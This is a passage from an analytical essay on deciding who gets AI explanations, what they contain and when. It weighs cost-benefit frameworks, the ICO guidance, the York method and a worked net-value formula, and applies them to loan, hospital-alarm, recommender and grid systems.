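Before a system goes into service, somebody has to decide who will get an explanation, what it will contain and when it will arrive. These choices depend on the user, since an engineer with weeks to inspect a generator can use an explanation that would be worthless to a pilot. They also depend on the project's purpose for the explanation. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the University of York for safety-critical projects, contrasts a project that must be able to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot tolerate any accident, so its engineers need to predict what the model will do.

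### Weighing costs against benefits

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, argue that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. In their framework, developers first describe the context: who will read the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply, and whether the system needs explanations to win users' trust or a safety certificate. They then review the available technical methods and choose the combination of global and local explanations whose benefits most exceed its costs.

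Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost. Companies have to design the explanations and store records of decisions, and they may have to accept a less accurate model, launch later, or reveal trade secrets. Explanations can conflict with other aims, such as security. They also limit future decisions, because people expect a bank to apply the reason it gives for one decision to later ones. In practice, money seems to matter more than technology. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports that companies did not see technical feasibility as a major obstacle.

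Requiring explanations can also harm people who never see them. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1 to 2 per cent of the world's GDP and that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of them. If banks keep a weaker detection model because they can explain it, criminals keep the money a better model would have caught. Explanations can also reduce privacy when they require storing personal data. Under European rules, an airport gate that compares travellers' faces with their passports should generally store no personal data, but without those data nobody can tell a rejected traveller what went wrong or test whether the gates reject people with darker skin more often.

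Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring a cost or benefit as low, medium or high when nobody can put a monetary value on it. They expect the benefits of explanation to rise with the harm a system can do, so they recommend detailed explanations after a serious accident and light ones for a Netflix suggestion.

This sliding scale works well for accident investigators, but not for every reader. In collision avoidance, for example, the harm is extreme but pilots have no time to consider reasons. The scores also leave open the hardest judgement, which is whether a "high" benefit outweighs three "medium" costs, and a company that scores its own costs has an incentive to inflate them. Beaudouin and colleagues propose a partial remedy for high-stakes systems. The operator would list everything that could go wrong, including a court's inability to find the cause of an accident because no logs exist,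 and then persuade an independent regulator that its explanations and other safeguards are sufficient.

### Choosing among kinds of explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance in 2020 for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six kinds of explanation. These examples show how each might look for the applicant who was refused a loan because of her debts and missed payment.

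| Kind | What the bank would tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Her debts and missed payment took her score below 60 |
| Responsibility | Who runs the model, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which records about her the bank used, and where it got them |
| Fairness | How the bank checks for bias, and whether similar applicants got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How often the model is right, and how the bank tests it |
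| Impact | What the refusal means for her, and what could change it |

The ICO's *Task 1* says organisations should usually prioritise explaining the rationale for a decision and who is responsible for it. Its *What are the contextual factors?* names five factors that affect what else people need: the domain, the impact of the decision, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. The kind of data matters, for example, because people can change how they spend money but not their genes. A refused borrower may therefore want reasons, while a patient with a genetic diagnosis may mainly want to know what it means and how reliable it is. For urgent decisions, the ICO also prioritises explaining the consequences and giving evidence that the system is safe.

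The ICO's advice partly resembles Kabir and colleagues' claim. The ICO recommends explaining safety and performance where a system is safety-critical, and fairness where people worry about discrimination. But it considers fairness explanations important for high-impact decisions in general, rather than reserving them for low-stakes systems. It also counts test results as a kind of explanation, so a hospital that agreed with London could follow much of the guidance by publishing the results of its trials.

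The guidance is a good checklist, but it doesn't say how much of each kind of explanation is enough. On impact, the ICO writes that there is "no hard and fast rule" and recommends deciding case by case. The guidance also covers only decisions about individuals that use personal data, so it doesn't help a grid operator. The ICO's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. A statutory code is coming, and courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO was still collecting evidence for it in October 2026, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

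### Starting from what the reader wants to do

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts with who needs an explanation and why. It lists eight groups, from the people a decision affects to regulators, investigators and insurers, and six purposes: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenging a decision, and continual improvement. The purpose determines when the explanation is needed and whether it should be local (about one output) or global (about the whole model), which narrows the choice of technical methods. For example, a regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs a global explanation beforehand, while a doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs a local one immediately.

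McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where doctors have to judge when a patient can come off a ventilator. They trained two neural networks on 1,839 admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. An attribution method showed that the first network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and relied more on things clinicians consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing. The second gave more weight to age and gender.

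A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known to ask about this. The attributions aren't enough to decide which network to approve, though, because a model that doesn't use gender or ethnicity can still be unfair. Tests in another hospital would be needed to show whether the first network would perform better there.

The York method is the best of the three for working out who needs which explanation and when. Its choice of technical methods is less convincing, and McDermid and colleagues call that part illustrative. They suggest attribution methods such as SHAP for people who want to challenge a decision, but Huang and Grote's idea of letting applicants put their own questions to the model would serve that purpose better. McDermid and colleagues also stress that no technical method can justify using a factor in a decision; the people who built the system have to do that.

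None of these methods determines how faithful an explanation has to be. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), most of which dates from about 2018, Sheh and Monteath say this depends on what the explanation is for. They require the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance. When a service robot surprises its owner, however, they think a reason the owner will accept may be better than the true one. That seems unwise because, as they note, a user may be unable to tell the two apart. If the robot later injures somebody, its owner may repeat the invented reason to the investigators.

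### Requirements that somebody can test

"The system shall explain its decisions clearly" is a useless requirement, because nobody could show that a system fails it. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, write that a requirement must state who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how to verify it. They drew up a guideline of ten properties from earlier research, three interviews with developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. They also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the guideline.

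Six requirements engineers wrote requirements 23.5 per cent faster with the tool, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality between the tool's requirements and manually written ones. Both samples are small. The developers also judged only the requirements, so the study cannot show whether the resulting explanations would help anyone.

Obaidi and colleagues also point out that people tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because they don't think of the disadvantages, so a survey of users is a poor basis for a requirement. They add that the best response to a confused user is sometimes to change the system so that it no longer needs explaining.

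A testable requirement for the bank's loan officers might be that, whenever the network recommends a refusal, the screen shows the two factors whose removal would raise the applicant's score most. The requirement might also specify that, in a trial, officers who see these factors must override at least 10 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations than officers who don't, and no more than 1 point more of the right ones.

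The bank needs a large trial to measure how explanations affect officers' overrides. Suppose officers without explanations override 40 per cent of wrong recommendations. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent among officers with explanations, the bank needs about 400 wrong recommendations in each group, even if every decision is independent. If the network is wrong 5 per cent of the time, that means 8,000 ordinary cases per group, so it is much quicker to plant errors in the trial cases. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent in the share of correct recommendations that officers override takes about 8,000 correct recommendations per group.

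### What an explanation for catching errors is worth

The limits in such a requirement should depend on what the mistakes cost. If the purpose of an explanation is to help somebody catch a system's errors, its value can be estimated with

net value per case = p × c × H − (1 − p) × o × K − t

The values below are invented, with costs in euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | How often the system is wrong | 5% |
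| c | Added chance that the person catches an error | 10 points |
| H | Harm averted by catching one | 100,000 |
| o | Added chance that the person overrides a correct output | 1 point |
| K | Cost of overriding one | 20,000 |
| t | Cost of the time the explanation takes | 50 |

Catching more errors saves 0.05 × 0.10 × 100,000 = 500 euros per case. Overriding more correct outputs costs 0.95 × 0.01 × 20,000 = 190 euros, and time costs 50 euros, so the explanation saves a net 260 euros per case. If it makes people 2 percentage points less likely to catch errors, as a persuasive explanation can, the 500 euro saving becomes a 100 euro loss and the explanation costs a net 340 euros per case.

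Because most outputs are correct, even small changes in o, the rate of wrong overrides, have a large effect. Each extra point of wrong overrides costs 190 euros here, while each extra point of error-catching is worth 50. A trial that counted only the errors people caught would miss this larger effect. With the other values unchanged, the explanation has to raise error-catching by 4.8 points to break even, and the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have raised it by about 2.

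The same explanation is also worth less as the system improves. It breaks even at an error rate of about 2.5 per cent and loses 148 euros per case at 1 per cent.

Higher stakes increase both the gain from a helpful explanation and the loss from a harmful one. If H and K both double, the gain rises from 260 to 570 euros and the loss from 340 to 630. Beaudouin and colleagues' sliding scale can therefore mislead, because severe harm makes it more important to find out whether an explanation works but is not evidence that it does.

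Since some errors do far more harm than others, anyone using the formula should calculate the first term separately for each kind.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the person whose application the bank refuses. If explanations made loan officers worse at their job, the bank should stop showing them the explanations, but it would still owe the applicant the reasons that the law and Vredenburgh's argument require.

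It also ignores what engineers can learn from failures. Suppose an explanation helps them find a fault, and fixing it cuts the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent. Over the next 10,000 cases, the system makes 100 fewer errors. If staff would have caught half of those anyway, and each of the rest would have caused 100,000 euros of harm, the fix saves 5 million euros. Showing every user an explanation worth 260 euros would gain 2.6 million over the same cases, so one explanation read by an engineer can be worth more than thousands read by users.

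The formula also omits the risks of disclosure. A competitor may copy a model from its explanations, and people may learn to game it. Beaudouin and colleagues give the examples of criminals who adapt to a fraud detector and websites that manipulate a search engine to rank higher. Organisations can reduce both problems by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Beaudouin and colleagues describe an EU regulation that required search engines to give a "reasoned description" of the main factors in their rankings without disclosing the algorithm or other trade secrets. An investigator or a court can see the rest in confidence.

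### Four systems

The methods work best in combination. The York method identifies who will read an explanation and why, and the ICO's list helps check that the people affected get everything they need. The formula shows whether staff should see an explanation while they work, and Beaudouin and colleagues' list of costs covers much of what the formula omits. Applying the methods to four systems gives roughly these requirements.

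| System and reader | Explanation | When | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film recommender:** viewer | One line on why the film appeared | On request | A button to hide the film |
| **Film recommender:** company analysts | Main factors behind the rankings | At regular reviews | Figures on what different groups see |
| **Loan model:** applicant | Factors and data actually used, what would change the result, whom to contact | With the refusal | Nothing |
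| **Loan model:** loan officer | Main factors, if a trial shows that they help | Before deciding | A second reviewer for borderline cases |
| **Loan model:** engineers and regulator | The full rule, or access to the model | Before launch and at audits | Approval and repayment rates by group, in part |
| **Hospital alarm:** nurse | The vital sign that triggered it | With the alarm | A fixed routine for every alarm |
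| **Hospital alarm:** engineers and regulator | What the model relies on | Before launch and after missed cases | A trial that compares wards, in part |
| **Hospital alarm:** patient or family | What happened and how reliable the alarm is | Afterwards | A doctor's own account |
| **Grid assistant:** operator | Simulated result of the advice, and the equipment it depends on | With the advice | The simulation alone, for most errors |
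| **Grid assistant:** engineers | Situations in which its advice fails | Before launch | Large numbers of simulated failures |
| **Grid assistant:** investigators | Log of data, advice and actions | After an incident | Rerunning the same version on saved data |

For the film recommender, even a useful explanation may not be worth reading. Suppose half the suggestions are bad, a bad film costs the viewer 50 cents' worth of time, and an explanation helps her avoid one bad film in ten. The explanation saves her 2.5 cents per suggestion, but spending ten seconds reading it costs her about 3. An optional explanation takes none of her time unless she chooses to open it. Checking for fairness is mainly a job for the company's analysts. The ICO mentions adverts for leadership roles that target men, a pattern nobody could detect from the explanation of a single advert. If the company used the same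 software to recommend jobs, it should treat the software more like the loan model.

The bank's earlier results show why loan officers should get explanations only after a trial. In that example, explanations made officers 40 points less likely to catch the network's errors and 5 points less likely to override its correct advice. If every wrong decision costs 2,000 euros and reading costs 3, the net value per application is

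0.2 × (−0.4) × 2,000 − 0.8 × (−0.05) × 2,000 − 3 = −83 euros

The applicant's explanation doesn't depend on this sum. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) quotes draft guidance on fully automated decisions in which the ICO asks for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome". A general leaflet about credit scoring would not provide that. If a readable model is about as accurate as the network, the bank should use it, because the same rule can then serve the applicant, the officer and the regulator. Some applicants may try to game the rule, for instance by moving a debt into a relative's name for a week, but the bank can check several months of records instead of keeping the rule secret.

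The hospital alarm's most dangerous error is failing to sound for a patient who needs help. Nurses have no explanation to check when the alarm stays silent, so the hospital can limit these errors only by testing the alarm and continuing to watch patients in other ways. Explanations can help nurses recognise false alarms, but they may also lead nurses to dismiss real ones. Suppose 80 per cent of alarms are false and each wastes 20 euros of a nurse's time. If an explanation raises the share of false alarms that nurses dismiss by 10 percentage points, it saves an average of 1.60 euros per alarm. If it also raises the share of real alarms they dismiss by 1 point, and each dismissal costs an average of 50,000 euros, it loses 100 euros per alarm. Nurses should therefore respond to every alarm and use the explanation to decide what to check first, which requires no more detail than "Oxygen falling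 for ten minutes".

On the grid, a simulation does most of the checking. Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's recommendations are bad and the simulation catches nine in ten of them. The rest, one in 500 of all recommendations, get through because the simulation uses the same faulty data as the assistant. Suppose also that each of these would cause 5 million euros of damage, and that operators would catch a fifth of them if a short note listed the power lines the advice depends on. The note would then be worth an average of 2,000 euros per recommendation before costs, and it would take a few seconds to read.

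The grid assistant's log should also be easy to keep. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a proposed recorder for self-driving cars that would hold only the last three hours of data. A car that plans ten times a second makes 108,000 plans in that time, while a grid assistant that gives 200 recommendations a day gives 73,000 in a year. Few of the assistant's records would contain personal data, so privacy law would seldom require the operator to delete them.
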